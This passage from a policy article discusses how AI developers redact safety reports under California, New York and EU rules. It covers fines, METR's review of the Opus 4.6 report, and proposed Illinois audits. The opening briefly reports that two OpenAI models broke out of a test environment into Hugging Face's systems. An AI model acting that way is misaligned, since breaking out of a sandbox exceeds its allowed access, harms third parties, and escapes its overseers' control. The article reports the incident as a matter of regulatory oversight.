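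An incident in July showed how little a regulator may know even when companies have promised it full reports. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The UK committee's request for METR's unredacted assessment, a published dispute over redaction, does not depend on any of these four sets of rules. Even California's limits may not apply to it, because they cover documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and METR published this assessment.

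### Broad grounds or narrow ones

Developers argue for broad grounds for redaction mainly because competitors also read their safety documents. Andrea Martinez, in an article on SB 53 for the American University Business Law Review, adds that developers often build and test models using other companies' information under confidentiality agreements. The law lets a developer redact published documents but, Martinez notes, gives it no such right for other disclosures. The wording supports this concern, since it protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and does not mention a supplier's. The risk seems modest in practice, because the law mostly requires summaries, which rarely need to include a supplier's secrets.

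A better argument for broad grounds for redaction is that narrow ones could make documents less informative. If a company could not redact a sensitive paragraph, it might never write it, and readers would not know that anything was missing. A law could prevent this only by specifying in much more detail what the document must contain.

Critics reply that broad grounds for redaction are acceptable only if someone can check how companies use them. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own safety framework. Developers also have little to fear from California's fines. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under the law. In Europe, a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or 3%.

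METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report gives each side some support. METR found fault with some of the labels but saw little public benefit in publishing the redacted passages. In this case, narrower grounds for redaction would therefore have achieved less than letting an independent reader see the whole document and ask about what it left out.

The Illinois audits may show whether the industry can accept such a reader. The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reported broad support for the plan among industry leaders. Legislators could go further and give officials the full text, as New York first intended, while still allowing developers broad grounds for redacting the public version. Developers could fairly object that a government office holding several companies' secrets would attract spies. California already limits access to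 its confidential summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A state that collected full reports would need at least that much protection, as well as staff able to understand them.
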